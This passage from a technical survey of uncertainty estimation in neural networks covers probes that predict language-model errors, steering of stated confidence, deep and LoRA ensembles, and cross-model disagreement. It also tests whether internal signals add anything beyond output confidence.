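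Correlated columns also make the coefficients less certain. Their standard errors are 1.7 times as large as with uncorrelated columns when $r$ is 0.8, and 3.2 times as large when $r$ is 0.95. Ridge regression stabilizes the coefficients by spreading weight across similar columns, and gives two identical columns half the weight each. With hundreds of hidden entries in the regression, some of the weight for predictive entropy may go to entries correlated with it, so a small coefficient is weak evidence that a signal is useless.

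A safer test is to remove a column, refit the regression and compare the scores on held-out data. *SpatialUQ* (2026) did this for an image classifier with a combination of four signals that had an AUC of 0.831. Removing predictive entropy lowered the AUC by 0.078, while removing output confidence raised it by 0.001, so confidence was redundant once entropy was included. But if two columns are nearly identical, removing either one barely changes the score, so one should also try removing both together.

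### From loss-prediction heads to "I know" probes

Researchers were training readouts to predict errors before today's language models existed. In *Learning Loss for Active Learning*, Yoo and Kweon (2019) attached a small network, called a loss-prediction head, to the intermediate layers of an image model. They trained it to predict which of two images had the higher loss, because the size of the loss keeps changing as the main network learns. They then selected images with high predicted loss for people to label.

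Kadavath and colleagues (*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, 2022) trained language models to estimate P(IK), the probability that they know the answer, from the question alone. Teplica, Liu and colleagues (*SCIURus*, 2025) describe probes of this kind as among the most effective methods on familiar kinds of question, though they transfer less well to others.

Teplica and colleagues trained P(IK) probes for eight models with 2 to 13 billion parameters. They sampled 32 answers to each question and used the share of correct ones as the label. The probe was a logistic regression on the last layer's output at the last token of the question. They report balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy on the two classes and is 50% for guessing. It ranged from 69% to 78% on TriviaQA. On multiple-choice questions from standardised tests it was mostly between 58% and 70%, but one probe,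 for Llama 2 13B, scored 50.1%. Teplica and colleagues don't compare the probes with output confidence, so guessing is the only baseline for these scores.

They mainly wanted to find where the signal arises. In one experiment, they blanked out the subject of a question, such as the name in "What is the owner of Google Street View?", and then restored the original hidden state at one layer and position at a time. If the answer and the probe's output depend on the same parts of the network, a restoration that brings the probability of the correct answer halfway back should also bring the probe's output halfway back. This rule explained more than 60% of the variance in the answer's probability for most questions. They also switched off one attention or MLP layer at a time. Changes in the probe's output matched losses in accuracy better than chance in 36 of 38 combinations of model and dataset,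 although the median share of variance explained ($R^2$) was only 0.33.

Teplica and colleagues conclude that largely the same parts of a model produce its answers and its uncertainty. But the probe reads the last layer, so anything that disrupts the answer is likely to disrupt the probe's input too. One would also expect this result if the probe mostly measured how strongly the model favours its own answer. Teplica and colleagues note that when the probe is confidently wrong, it may be following the model's incorrect top choice.

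### Judging finished answers and past tokens

Subramani, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *The ACUTE Protocol*, average a model's hidden vectors over the tokens of an answer it has already written, and train a classifier to predict from that average whether the answer is correct. Their classifier is a random forest, which averages many decision trees and so can use more than one direction. In early experiments it did only slightly better than logistic regression, which suggests that a linear readout can capture most of the signal.

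They measure how useful a score is for deciding which answers to accept. Let $u$ be the level of risk, between 0 and 1. A user accepts an answer if its score is above $u$, and

$$\text{EURO}(u) = \frac{(1-u)\,N_{\text{correct, accepted}} + u\,N_{\text{wrong, withheld}}}{(1-u)\,N_{\text{correct}} + u\,N_{\text{wrong}}}$$

At high risk, withholding wrong answers counts for more than accepting correct ones. AUC-EURO averages this measure over all values of $u$. It is 1 for a perfect score, but it can also be quite high for an uninformative one. If half the answers are correct, assigning every answer a score of 0.5 gives an AUC-EURO of 0.75.

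The table gives AUC-EURO averaged over six models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. The tasks are MMLU questions, calls to software tools, and one-sentence summaries of scientific papers.

| Score | MMLU | Tool calls | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the whole answer | 0.72 | 0.53 | 0.66 |
| Same, recalibrated with a smooth curve | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| Activations from the best late layer | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.77 |
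| Activations from all layers, 20 numbers per layer | 0.81 | 0.88 | 0.78 |

The activations gave the largest improvement on tool calls. Recalibrated probability was almost uninformative there, since it scored 0.78, the same as giving every call a confidence equal to the models' overall accuracy. With Gemma 3 12B, the activation classifiers did better after 25 training examples than recalibrated probability did after 1,000. The activations gave almost no improvement on summaries.

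But this baseline is weak for long answers because it multiplies the probabilities of all the tokens. An answer of 50 tokens, each with a probability of 0.99, scores only 0.61. Averaging over the tokens might have worked better. Subramani and colleagues also don't describe using separate data to choose the best late layer, so the scores in that row may be slightly too high. The scores in the last row, which uses all layers, are similar, so layer selection can't account for the whole improvement.

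In *LLMs linearly represent the accuracy of their next-token predictions*, Drori fitted a linear map to a different quantity in Llama 3.2 1B, the logit that the model had given each token one position earlier. The map predicted this logit from the hidden vector at the token itself. $R^2$ was above 0.6 in the second half of the network, except for the last layer.

In the text "The sky is pink", this probe reads the vector at "pink", after the model has received that word, and estimates the logit the model had given it. A forecast of the loss would have to use the vector at "is", which might contain much less information about it. A token's logit also doesn't determine its loss on its own, since logits of 5, 3 and 1 give the same losses as logits of 4, 2 and 0. Drori calls the work a quick experiment and reports no held-out test or baseline. The average logit of each word would be a useful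 baseline, because a probe could explain part of the variation just by recognising common words.

### What a good probe score leaves open

A probe can score well by detecting a question's subject. Suppose a model gets 90% of geography questions right and 40% of chemistry questions, and a test contains equal numbers of each. A probe that detects only the subject has an AUROC of 0.77, although it can't distinguish right answers from wrong ones within either subject. Such a probe would still be useful for deciding which answers to check, but its score would not be evidence that the model represents its own errors.

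The text a model has already written may also help predict whether its answer will be wrong. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* tested a probe on the first 48 tokens of answers that had not yet reached a conclusion. The probe predicted the correctness of the eventual answer with an AUROC of 0.758, compared with 0.515 for the mean and minimum log-probability of those tokens. A simple classifier using only the words of the prompt and those 48 tokens reached 0.641, and a fine-tuned language model did better than that classifier. The probe clearly beat the log-probabilities, but not every text-based method.

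A probe can score highly even if the hidden state contains no information that the output lacks. Each logit is a weighted sum of the entries in the normalised final hidden vector, so a probe on a late layer can use the same directions as the output. When Carmichael controlled for output confidence and norm, his probe's correlation with the loss fell by nearly half.

Finally, the network may not use the direction the probe found. Testing this requires changing the hidden state and observing what the model does. One method is steering, which adds a multiple of the direction to the hidden state while the model runs.

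Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues (2026), in *On Reasoning Correctness Directions*, studied a 3-million-parameter model that they had trained to solve number puzzles. The model had to reach a target by combining six given numbers, and could go back when an attempt failed. Early in the solution, a probe could predict better than chance whether the final answer would be correct, and its AUROC reached about 0.94 by the end. But steering along the probe's direction did not consistently improve the solutions. Neither did steering along the difference between average activations in successful and failed attempts, or along directions optimised specifically to make correct answers more likely.

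This test is demanding because a signal that an attempt is failing need not contain the solution. A model could use the signal to decide when to backtrack, even if pushing the signal towards "correct" didn't help it. The result is evidence against using the probe's direction to improve reasoning, but the signal might still affect other behaviour.

*Are LLM Uncertainty and Correctness Encoded by the Same Features?* (2026) used sparse autoencoders, which break a hidden vector into a few active features. Suppressing features associated only with wrong answers had no effect on the output, but suppressing features associated with both wrong answers and high predictive entropy reduced that entropy by 75% and slightly raised accuracy. Three of these features from a single layer predicted correctness with an AUROC within 0.02 of predictive entropy's.

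### Do hidden states drive stated confidence?

The causal evidence is clearer for the confidence that a model states in words. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) gave Gemma 3 27B trivia questions with its own earlier answers and asked it to choose one of ten confidence ratings, from "No chance" to "Almost certain". They wanted to know whether the model works out its confidence when it has to state it, or forms it earlier and retrieves it.

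The experiments focused on the newline directly after the answer. The hidden state there can't reflect the request for a rating, which comes later in the prompt. If changing this state changes the rating, the model must have begun to assess the answer before it reached the request.

The steering direction was the average hidden state on 25 high-confidence trials minus the average on 25 low-confidence ones. Adding this direction at the newline raised the model's stated confidence and subtracting it lowered the confidence, with the largest effects in layers 21 to 25 of 62. Steering also worked at the colon just before the rating, where the effect peaked in later layers, 30 to 35. Steering at the token after the newline, the control position, had no effect.

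Kumaran and colleagues checked this with other interventions:

- They replaced the answer's token embeddings with averages, which reduced the stated confidence to the lowest rating. Restoring the original state at the newline in layer 25 recovered 24% of the lost confidence, while restoring the control token recovered none.
- They copied the newline's state from one question to another. A state from a low-confidence question lowered the rating of a high-confidence one, and the reverse also held. Swaps between questions with similar confidence controlled for the disruption that any foreign state might cause.
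- They stopped the colon from attending to the newline. With a short prompt, this changed up to about 21% of ratings, compared with about 10% when they blocked attention to the control token. Blocking attention from the colon to the question and answer had no more effect than the control.

These results support the idea that the model forms a confidence signal just after the answer and retrieves it later. Restoring one state recovered only part of the confidence, so other routes probably contribute too. Most of the effects also appeared in Qwen 2.5 7B and the reasoning model Magistral Small. In Magistral, however, replacing the newline's state with an average had no more effect than replacing the control token's state, perhaps because similar information was available at the end of its written reasoning.

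Kumaran and colleagues also used ridge regression to find out what the newline's hidden state contains. They predicted the stated confidence from six summaries of the answer's token log-probabilities, such as their mean and minimum, and then added the hidden state to the regression. The log-probabilities explained 10% of the variance and the hidden state explained a further 38%, so the stated confidence depends on more than token probabilities. But it was no better at detecting errors, with an AUROC for correctness of 0.71, compared with 0.75 for the mean log-probability of the answer's tokens.

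The probes also predicted stated confidence from the control token, where steering had no effect. Someone who had only trained probes might have concluded that the model used the information there too.

Steering a model along a confidence direction can change its decisions as well as its ratings. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) steered Gemma 3 27B on 500 questions that it could decline to answer. The model declined 66.5% of them under the strongest steering towards low confidence and 7.0% under the strongest steering towards high confidence. The steering direction came from comparing trials by the gap between the model's confidence in its best answer and its confidence in declining, so it may partly encode the choice to decline.

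*Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) tried to separate Gemma 4's choice to answer or decline from the correctness of its answers. One probe predicted the choice with an AUROC of 0.94. Another predicted correctness with an AUROC of only about 0.66. The two probes' weight vectors were almost perpendicular, with a cosine of -0.01.

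## The case for ensemble disagreement

Output probabilities, attention weights, norms and probes all come from one trained network, but training could have produced many others. If every ripe fruit in a training set is red and soft, and every unripe one is green and hard, a network could learn to go by colour or by softness and fit the data equally well either way. For a red but hard fruit, the colour rule might give "ripe" a probability of 0.95, while the softness rule might give it 0.05. Neither output shows that the training data supported both rules.

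Researchers who favour ensembles train several networks and compare their predictions. Networks with a low loss should give roughly the same answer when the training data determine it, but can differ when the data do not. The size of the difference is therefore a measure of model uncertainty.

### How to train a deep ensemble

A deep ensemble is a set of networks, usually of the same design, that engineers train separately for the same task. The recipe of Lakshminarayanan and colleagues requires few changes to ordinary training:

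1. Choose a proper scoring rule, such as log loss, as the training loss.
2. Create several networks (five by default) with different random starting parameters.
3. Train each network on the whole training set, with the examples in a different random order.
4. For a new input, average the networks' output probabilities.

An optional extra step also trains each network on slightly altered inputs, with the alterations chosen to raise the loss.

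The members learn from the same examples, so they differ only because of their starting parameters and the order of the data. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found that this produced enough variety. Bagging, a common alternative, trains each member on a random resample that contains only about 63% of the distinct examples, and it made their ensembles worse.

When the answer is a number, each network outputs a mean $\mu_m$ and a variance $\sigma_m^2$. With $M$ networks and an average mean of $\mu_*$, the variance of the combined prediction is

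$$\sigma_*^2 = \frac{1}{M}\sum_m \sigma_m^2 + \frac{1}{M}\sum_m (\mu_m - \mu_*)^2$$

The left-hand sum is the noise the networks predict in the answers, and the right-hand sum is their disagreement. If two networks forecast temperatures of 20 and 24 degrees, each with a variance of 1, the combined variance is 1 + 4 = 5.

### Variance, differing answers and mutual information

For classifiers, the simplest measure of disagreement is the variance of the probabilities that the members give to one answer. Another is the share of pairs of members whose top answers differ. If three of five networks predict "cat" and two predict "dog", six of the ten pairs differ, a share of 0.6.

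Mutual information uses the whole output distribution. It is the entropy of the averaged prediction $\bar p$ minus the average entropy of the members' predictions $p_m$:

$$I = H(\bar p) - \frac{1}{M}\sum_m H(p_m) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_m \sum_i p_{m,i}\log\frac{p_{m,i}}{\bar p_i}$$

The expression on the right is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence of the members from their mean, or Jensen–Shannon divergence. The two measures are therefore equal for an ensemble with equal weights. In *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, Kirsch (2024) explains mutual information as how much we expect uncertainty about the prediction to fall when we learn which parameters produced it.

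The table shows four ensembles, each with two networks, answering a yes-or-no question. Entropies and mutual information are in nats, calculated with natural logarithms.

| Probabilities of "yes" | Entropy of the average | Average entropy | Mutual information | Variance | Top answers differ? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.69 | 0.33 | 0.37 | 0.16 | Yes |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0 | 0 | Tie |
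| 0.51 and 0.49 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.0002 | 0.0001 | Yes |
| 0.99 and 0.6 | 0.51 | 0.36 | 0.14 | 0.04 | No |

The first two ensembles have the same average prediction, 0.5, and so the same entropy, 0.69. Mutual information is higher for the ensemble whose networks disagree, predicting 0.9 and 0.1, than for the one whose networks all predict 0.5.

How often the networks' top answers differ can be a misleading measure of disagreement. In a two-class task, networks that give the same class probabilities of 0.51 and 0.49 count as disagreeing even though their predictions are almost identical, while networks that give it 0.99 and 0.6 count as agreeing despite a large difference in confidence.

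### Disagreement and loss

An averaged prediction of 0.5 has a loss of 0.69 whichever answer is right, so the first two ensembles in the table always have the same loss. Disagreement changes the losses of the individual members. When the members predict 0.9 and 0.1, one has a loss of 0.11 and the other 2.30, an average of 1.20. When both predict 0.5, the average is 0.69. Someone who had only the network at 0.9 would forecast a loss of 0.33 from its entropy, and the other network's prediction suggests that this may be much too low.

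Disagreement should not reflect loss that comes from noisy answers. Networks trained on many tosses of a fair coin would all output 0.5. Their loss would be 0.69 on every toss and their disagreement zero, and more training data would change neither. Much of a language model's loss may come from this kind of noise, since a text can often continue in several ways. The entropy of the ensemble's averaged prediction would therefore be a better starting point for forecasting its loss, because it includes both the noise and the disagreement. Disagreement is more useful for finding inputs on which more training data would help.

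### The ambiguity decomposition

For squared error, an exact formula connects disagreement with error. Krogh and Vedelsby (1994), in *Neural Network Ensembles, Cross Validation, and Active Learning*, derived it for networks that predict a number. Let $f$ be the correct value for some input, $V_m$ the prediction of member $m$, and $\bar V$ the average prediction. The squared error of one member is

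$$(f - V_m)^2 = (f - \bar V)^2 + 2(f - \bar V)(\bar V - V_m) + (\bar V - V_m)^2$$

Averaging over the members removes the middle term, because the differences $\bar V - V_m$ add up to zero. Rearranging gives

$$\underbrace{(f - \bar V)^2}_{\text{ensemble error}} = \underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_m (f - V_m)^2}_{\text{average member error}} - \underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_m (V_m - \bar V)^2}_{\text{ambiguity}}$$

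An ensemble's ambiguity is the variance of its members' predictions. Suppose the correct value is 10 and two members predict 8 and 14. Their squared errors are 4 and 16, an average of 10. The ensemble predicts the mean, 11, so its squared error is 1. The ambiguity is 9, which is the difference between the members' average squared error and the ensemble's.

Since the ensemble's error can't be negative, the average member error is at least as large as the ambiguity. So when the members disagree widely on an input, their average error on it must be large, but it can also be large when they disagree little. If the members had predicted 13 and 15, the ambiguity would be only 1, but the average member error would be 17 and the ensemble's error 16.

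Krogh and Vedelsby assume that the correct values contain no noise. Random noise with variance $s^2$ would raise the expected error of each member and of the ensemble by $s^2$. The ambiguity would stay the same because its formula does not include the correct value, so researchers can also compute it on inputs whose correct values are unknown.

Krogh and Vedelsby used the disagreement among an ensemble's networks, which they called ambiguity, to decide which examples to label. They trained five small networks to approximate a square wave, starting from a single example. At each step they drew 800 random inputs and added the one with the largest ambiguity to the training set. The resulting ensembles had lower errors than ensembles trained on randomly chosen examples, and their results varied less from run to run.

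The formula also shows that increasing disagreement lowers the ensemble's error if the members' errors do not rise. Krogh and Vedelsby tried to increase it by withholding a different part of the data from each network. With 200 examples, withholding 40 from each network gave about the same ensemble error as withholding none, so the extra disagreement only made up for the lost data. In other set-ups, withholding data sometimes helped and sometimes hurt.

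### When disagreement equals test error

Disagreement can also be used to estimate a classifier's error rate without labelled test data. Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement*, trained pairs of networks and counted how often their top answers differed on new images. If each network is wrong on a third of the images, the two could disagree on anywhere from none of the images, if they make identical mistakes, to two thirds, if they never err on the same image. In practice, the disagreement rate was close to the error rate. The table gives averages over 100 ResNet18 networks trained on 10,000 images from CIFAR-10.

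| What differed between the networks | Test error | Differing answers |
|---|---|---|
| Training images and starting parameters | 33.6% | 34.8% |
| Training images only | 34.1% | 35.4% |
| Starting parameters only | 33.7% | 30.7% |
| Order of the training images only | 33.5% | 30.2% |

Nakkiran and Bansal had already found in 2020 that two networks trained on separate data disagree about as often as either one is wrong on test data. Jiang and colleagues expected networks trained on the same images to disagree far less often, but the disagreement rate was only a few percentage points lower.

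They prove that the rate at which two networks disagree equals the error rate, on average over training runs, if the ensemble is calibrated. The ensemble's probability for a class is the share of trained networks that choose it, rather than the average of their probabilities. For two classes, the proof considers all the inputs on which a share $q$ of the networks choose class 0. Two randomly drawn networks disagree on such an input with probability $2q(1-q)$. Calibration means that class 0 is correct for a share $q$ of these inputs. On those, a random network errs with probability $1-q$. On the rest, class 1 is correct and a random network errs with probability $q$. The error rate across all these inputs is therefore $q(1-q) + (1-q)q = 2q(1-q)$, which equals the disagreement rate.

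With $q = 0.8$, the expected error and disagreement rates are both 32%, but they are not equal on individual inputs. A randomly chosen network errs 20% of the time when class 0 is correct and 80% of the time when class 1 is correct, while the expected disagreement is 32% in both cases. Jiang and colleagues cite Nakkiran and Bansal's finding that disagreement exceeds error on a significant fraction of real inputs and falls below it on others, and that these differences cancel out over the dataset. The result therefore helps estimate a network's accuracy on a new batch of data, but does not show which answers are wrong.

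It also estimates a single network's error, not the ensemble's. In the example, the majority answer is always class 0, which is wrong only 20% of the time.

### Kirsch and Gal's criticism

Kirsch and Gal (2022) argue in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"* that the theorem adds little to the assumption of calibration. The probability that two random networks agree is $\sum_k \bar p_k^2$, where $\bar p_k$ is the share of networks that choose class $k$. This is also the accuracy that a random member would have if the ensemble's probabilities were correct. Disagreement therefore equals error exactly when the ensemble's predicted accuracy is right on average.

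Jiang and colleagues note that the argument also applies to a single calibrated network if one draws two random answers from its output distribution and checks whether they differ. The theorem is therefore not evidence that one network's output probabilities are insufficient.

Kirsch and Gal also point out that the share of differing answers measures total uncertainty, of which model uncertainty is only a part. The networks at 0.51 and 0.49 are an example.

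Their main practical objection is that the method is circular. Disagreement is a good estimate of error only if the ensemble is calibrated on the new data, and checking this requires the labels the method was meant to avoid. Jiang and colleagues accept this point, but suggest that one can perhaps assume calibration on familiar data.

Kirsch and Gal tested that suggestion with 25 networks trained on CIFAR-10. Calibration worsened as they included inputs with more disagreement, even on ordinary CIFAR-10 test images. Calibration was worse overall on CINIC-10, which adds shrunken ImageNet photographs of the same classes. An ensemble can thus be well calibrated over a whole dataset but poorly calibrated on the inputs where its members disagree most.

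Disagreement was still informative in these tests, since the error rate rose almost linearly with it. Calibration does not explain this pattern. It also does not explain why Jiang and colleagues got good estimates from only two networks, even though two-member ensembles were very badly calibrated.

### When the members share an error

Ensemble disagreement gives no warning when all the members are wrong in the same way. In the fruit example, colour might be easier than softness for networks of one design to learn. They would then all classify the red but hard fruit as ripe, although the training data didn't show whether such fruit is ripe. A deep ensemble samples only the solutions that its design and training procedure tend to reach, so disagreement can be low even where the data would allow a different answer. Mislabelled training data can have the same effect. If every picture of a wolf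 in the training set is labelled "dog", the members will agree on the wrong answer.

Averaging can also shrink disagreement. Suppose four networks give "yes" probabilities of 0.9, 0.1, 0.9 and 0.1. Their mutual information is 0.37 nats. If they are grouped into two ensembles, each with one network at 0.9 and one at 0.1, both ensembles predict 0.5. The mutual information computed across the two ensembles is then zero, because the networks disagree only within each pair. In general, if members are independent draws from the same training procedure, the variance between averages of $M$ members is $1/M$ of the variance between single members.

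Kirsch showed this with 24 networks trained on CIFAR-10, which he split into equal groups of up to 12. As the groups grew, the mutual information between the groups fell towards zero on unfamiliar images of house numbers, and gradually became less useful for distinguishing those images from familiar ones.

He suggests that something similar happens inside large networks. A wide layer combines the outputs of many neurons, so it may average over its varied parts much as an ensemble averages over its members. Several large networks would then resemble an ensemble of ensembles and disagree less than small networks, even on inputs that the training data barely cover.

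Kirsch tested this with ensembles of ten networks, each with two hidden layers, that classify handwritten digits. As the layers became wider, mutual information fell on both digits and unfamiliar pictures of clothing, while accuracy stayed about the same. But the wider ensembles were slightly better at telling clothing from digits. Mutual information could still be used to rank the inputs, but because it had shrunk, a threshold chosen for small networks would fail on large ones. Kirsch cites a study by Fellaji and Pennerath that found the same improvement for digits but a significant deterioration for networks trained on CIFAR-10.

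In another experiment, Kirsch extracted ten smaller networks from a single wide one by training masks that switched off some of its weights. He trained the masks to make the smaller networks differ as much as possible while still classifying the training digits well. The smaller networks' mutual information was close to that of ten separately trained wide networks, so the original network did contain parts that could disagree, as his explanation requires. He cautions that this does not prove that averaging over such parts causes wide networks to lose disagreement. The mask training also rewarded disagreement directly, so some of the disagreement may come from that training instead of the network's ordinary operation.

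### Cheaper ensembles

Training and running five networks takes about five times as much computation as one, so researchers have looked for sources of disagreement that need less. Many networks are already trained with dropout, which sets a random selection of neurons to zero at each step so that the network does not depend too heavily on any of them. Monte Carlo dropout keeps dropout on after training. The user runs the same input several times, with different neurons set to zero each time, and measures how much the outputs vary.

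Dropout requires no additional training or memory, but each prediction still takes several passes. The passes also share one set of trained weights, and Xia, Zhang and colleagues (2021) argue in *RBUE* that the outputs are therefore too closely correlated and understate the uncertainty. In the fruit example, leaving out some neurons of a network that relies on colour will not usually produce one that relies on softness.

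The amount of variation also depends on the dropout rate $p$, the probability of setting a neuron to zero. In Xia and colleagues' simplified analysis of one layer with activations $x_k$, the variance of the output is $p(1-p)\sum_k x_k^2$. Raising the rate from 0.1 to 0.5 multiplies this variance by 2.8, although the network has learned nothing new. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues similarly argue that a sensible estimate of model uncertainty has to depend on the training data, which a fixed dropout rate does not.

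Xia and colleagues propose randomising the activation function. The usual function, ReLU, replaces negative values with zero, while their version sometimes leaves them unchanged. They also describe two ways of getting several ensemble members from one training run. A snapshot ensemble repeatedly raises and lowers the learning rate, which controls the size of each training step, and saves a copy of the network each time it settles. A TreeNet shares its early layers and then splits into branches that each act as a member. According to Xia and colleagues, both are usually less accurate and less well calibrated than a deep ensemble.

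### Adapter ensembles for language models

Training a large language model from scratch several times is rarely affordable, so most ensembles of language models begin with one pretrained model. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, leaves the model's weights $W_0$ fixed and trains a small correction to them, called an adapter. *Uncertainty-Aware Adaptation of Large Language Models for Protein-Protein Interaction Analysis* (2025) trains several adapters independently and averages the predictions of the resulting models. Member $m$ uses the weights

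$$W_m = W_0 + B_m A_m$$

where $B_m$ is a tall, narrow matrix and $A_m$ a short, wide one. If $W_0$ has 4,096 rows and columns and the narrow dimension is 8, an adapter has 65,536 parameters in place of 16.8 million, or 0.4% as many. Each member still needs its own forward pass, so the savings are in training and memory.

In *LoRA ensembles for large language model fine-tuning* (2023), the adapters' random starting values and the order of the data both helped make the ensemble members differ. Using five adapters gave a larger improvement over a single model than using five dropout passes, though the benefit of each additional adapter shrank.

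*LoRA-Ensemble* (2024) found that, with 16 members and a set of skin-lesion images, adapters differed more than full copies of a model in both weights and predictions, even though adapters change far fewer parameters. The full copies all started from the same pretrained weights and stayed close to them during fine-tuning, whereas the adapters moved the weights in nearly perpendicular directions.

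Some recent methods train the adapters jointly. *Soft Specialists* (2026) uses adapters that interact during training. *On the Construction and Implications of Low-Loss Valleys in LoRA-based Bayesian Inference* (2026) trains a continuous curve of adapters and measures the mutual information between points along it. Because the training objective can itself make the members differ, researchers who use these methods have to show that the differences come from gaps in the data.

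Disagreement within any adapter ensemble can miss errors inherited from the pretrained model. The members share all of that model's knowledge and mistakes, so they disagree mostly about what the fine-tuning data left open. If the pretrained model has learned a wrong date from its training text and the fine-tuning data never mention the event, all the adapters are likely to give that date.

### Repeated sampling and comparisons between models

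Sampling several answers from one language model measures the spread of that model's output distribution, whereas an ensemble can also measure disagreement between models. Suppose one model gives "yes" a probability of 0.9 and another gives it 0.1. A thousand answers from the first model will give a precise estimate of 0.9 and of the entropy, 0.33 nats, but no number of them will reveal the second model's prediction. Sampling helps with differences in wording, as in the calibration tests of Nakkiran and colleagues, but a model that gives the same wrong answer every time will still look certain.

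Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026), in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, combine sampling with a comparison between models. They score how similar two answers are in meaning and compute three quantities:

- Within-model uncertainty is 1 minus the average similarity between a model's own answers.
- Total uncertainty is 1 minus the average similarity between its answers and those of the comparison models.
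- Model uncertainty is the total minus the within-model part.

If a model always gives the same answer, its within-model uncertainty is 0. If that answer has an average similarity of 0.2 to the comparison models' answers, the total uncertainty and the model uncertainty are both 0.8. Model uncertainty is the total minus the within-model uncertainty, so unlike mutual information, it can be negative. Suppose a model answers A 60% of the time and B 40% of the time, the comparison models always answer A, and A and B have a similarity of 0. The within-model uncertainty is 0.48, the total is 0.40, and the model uncertainty is -0.08.

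Hamidieh and colleagues used five instruction-tuned models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, each from a different developer. They compared taking two answers from each model with taking ten from a single model, so both methods used the same number of answers. Disagreement between models was most informative when sampling from one model gave the least information. Among the 5% of answers with the lowest within-model uncertainty, wrong answers had significantly higher disagreement between models than right ones, and this separation weakened as within-model uncertainty rose. The method worked best on tasks with a single correct answer, such as factual questions.

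These models differ in their training data, design and post-training, whereas the members of a deep ensemble usually differ only in random choices. They are therefore less likely to all share one model's peculiar mistakes, but their disagreement may only reflect that one model knows less than another. Models from different developers also learn from overlapping text, and if they have all learned a popular misconception, both the within-model and the between-model measures will be low.

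A second model can also judge an answer without writing one. In Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, the second model processes the question and the first model's answer in a single forward pass, and the signal is how improbable it finds the answer's tokens. For an answer of $T$ tokens to which the second model gives probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_T$, the cross-model perplexity is

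$$\exp\Big(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p_t\Big)$$

Two tokens with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.02 give a perplexity of 10. In one example, Llama 3 8B confidently answered that the United States entered the Second World War in 1942, but Qwen2.5 7B gave "1942" a low probability.

On MMLU, cross-model perplexity had an average AUROC of 0.73, compared with 0.59 for the first model's entropy, although the first model's own signals did better on some sets of trivia answers. Gorbett and Jana found no significant relation on MMLU between the AUROC of cross-model perplexity and how much more accurate the second model was, which suggests that the second model need not be the stronger one. Having the second model write its own answer and checking whether the two answers matched detected errors even better, but took ten to a hundred times as much computation per question.

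## Do internal signals add anything to output confidence?

Most of the signals described so far correlate with errors in at least some networks. Output confidence does too, and every network already computes it, so an internal signal is worth measuring only if it adds something. A raw correlation with the loss can't show this. Let $s$ be the signal, $\ell$ the loss and $c$ one minus the output confidence. The partial correlation between signal and loss, controlling for $c$, is

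$$\rho_{s\ell\cdot c} = \frac{\rho_{s\ell}-\rho_{sc}\,\rho_{\ell c}}{\sqrt{(1-\rho_{sc}^2)(1-\rho_{\ell c}^2)}}$$

Suppose $c$ has a correlation of 0.7 with the loss.

| Signal | Correlation with loss | Correlation with $c$ | Partial correlation with loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.02 |
| B | 0.30 | 0 | 0.42 |

Signal A looks better on its own, but Signal B is much more useful to someone who already has the output confidence, because Signal A almost entirely repeats that confidence.

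The five views imply different partial correlations. If output probabilities suffice, the partial correlation should fall to about zero once the controls describe the output distribution well, except where the network is miscalibrated. Supporters of attention entropy or activation norms expect their signal to keep some of its correlation. Supporters of trained readouts expect a fitted direction to stay correlated where ready-made formulas do not. Supporters of ensembles expect every signal from a single network to miss errors that the network has learned as facts.

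### A probe for what confidence leaves unexplained

Carmichael designed his study of per-token loss around this problem. The procedure has five steps:

1. At each token position in a set of Wikipedia articles, record the loss, the output confidence and the norm of the residual stream at one layer.
2. Fit a linear regression that forecasts the loss from the confidence and the norm.
3. Label a token 1 if its loss is above the forecast and 0 if it is not.
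4. Train a linear probe on the residual stream at that layer to predict the labels, leaving the language model unchanged.
5. On held-out text, compute the Spearman partial correlation between the probe's score and the loss, again controlling for confidence and norm.

In the earlier weather example, the model gives "clear" a probability of 0.70. If the regression forecasts a loss of 1.0, the token gets the label 0 when the next word is "clear" (a loss of 0.36) and 1 when it is "grey" (1.61). The hidden vector is the same in both cases, so no probe can distinguish them. A probe can only learn which kinds of context tend to produce losses above the forecast. Because the next word is partly random, even a perfect probe's correlation stays well below 1.

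Step 5 controls for confidence a second time because step 2 doesn't completely remove its effect. The loss falls along a curve as confidence rises, so a linear forecast is too high at some confidence levels and too low at others. The labels therefore still depend partly on confidence, and so does the probe.

### Why entropy is the harder control

The table shows the probe's correlation with the loss under different controls for GPT-2 small, Qwen 2.5 7B and Pythia 410M. Pythia is a family of research models that share their training data and most of their training procedure.

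| Controls | GPT-2 | Qwen 2.5 7B | Pythia 410M |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.514 | 0.650 | 0.175 |
| Norm | 0.514 | 0.646 | 0.212 |
| Confidence | 0.289 | 0.236 | 0.092 |
| Confidence and norm | 0.289 | 0.240 | 0.107 |
| Confidence and norm, with a curved fit | 0.319 | 0.259 | 0.120 |
| Confidence, norm and predictive entropy | 0.211 | 0.103 | 0.035 |

Across 14 models from six families, controlling for confidence and norm removed an average of 60.3% of the raw correlation (range 43.8% to 75.8%). Confidence accounted for nearly all of this reduction. A small neural network fitted to the same two controls left slightly more of the correlation in place, so a curved relation between confidence and loss doesn't explain the remainder.

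However, output confidence is only one number from a distribution over tens of thousands of tokens. Suppose a model gives its top token a probability of 0.5. If one other token has the remaining 0.5, the predictive entropy is 0.69. If 50 other tokens share it equally, the entropy is 2.65. A calibrated model's average loss would equal the entropy in each case, although its output confidence is 0.5 in both. A probe that merely detected this difference in entropy would pass the standard controls.

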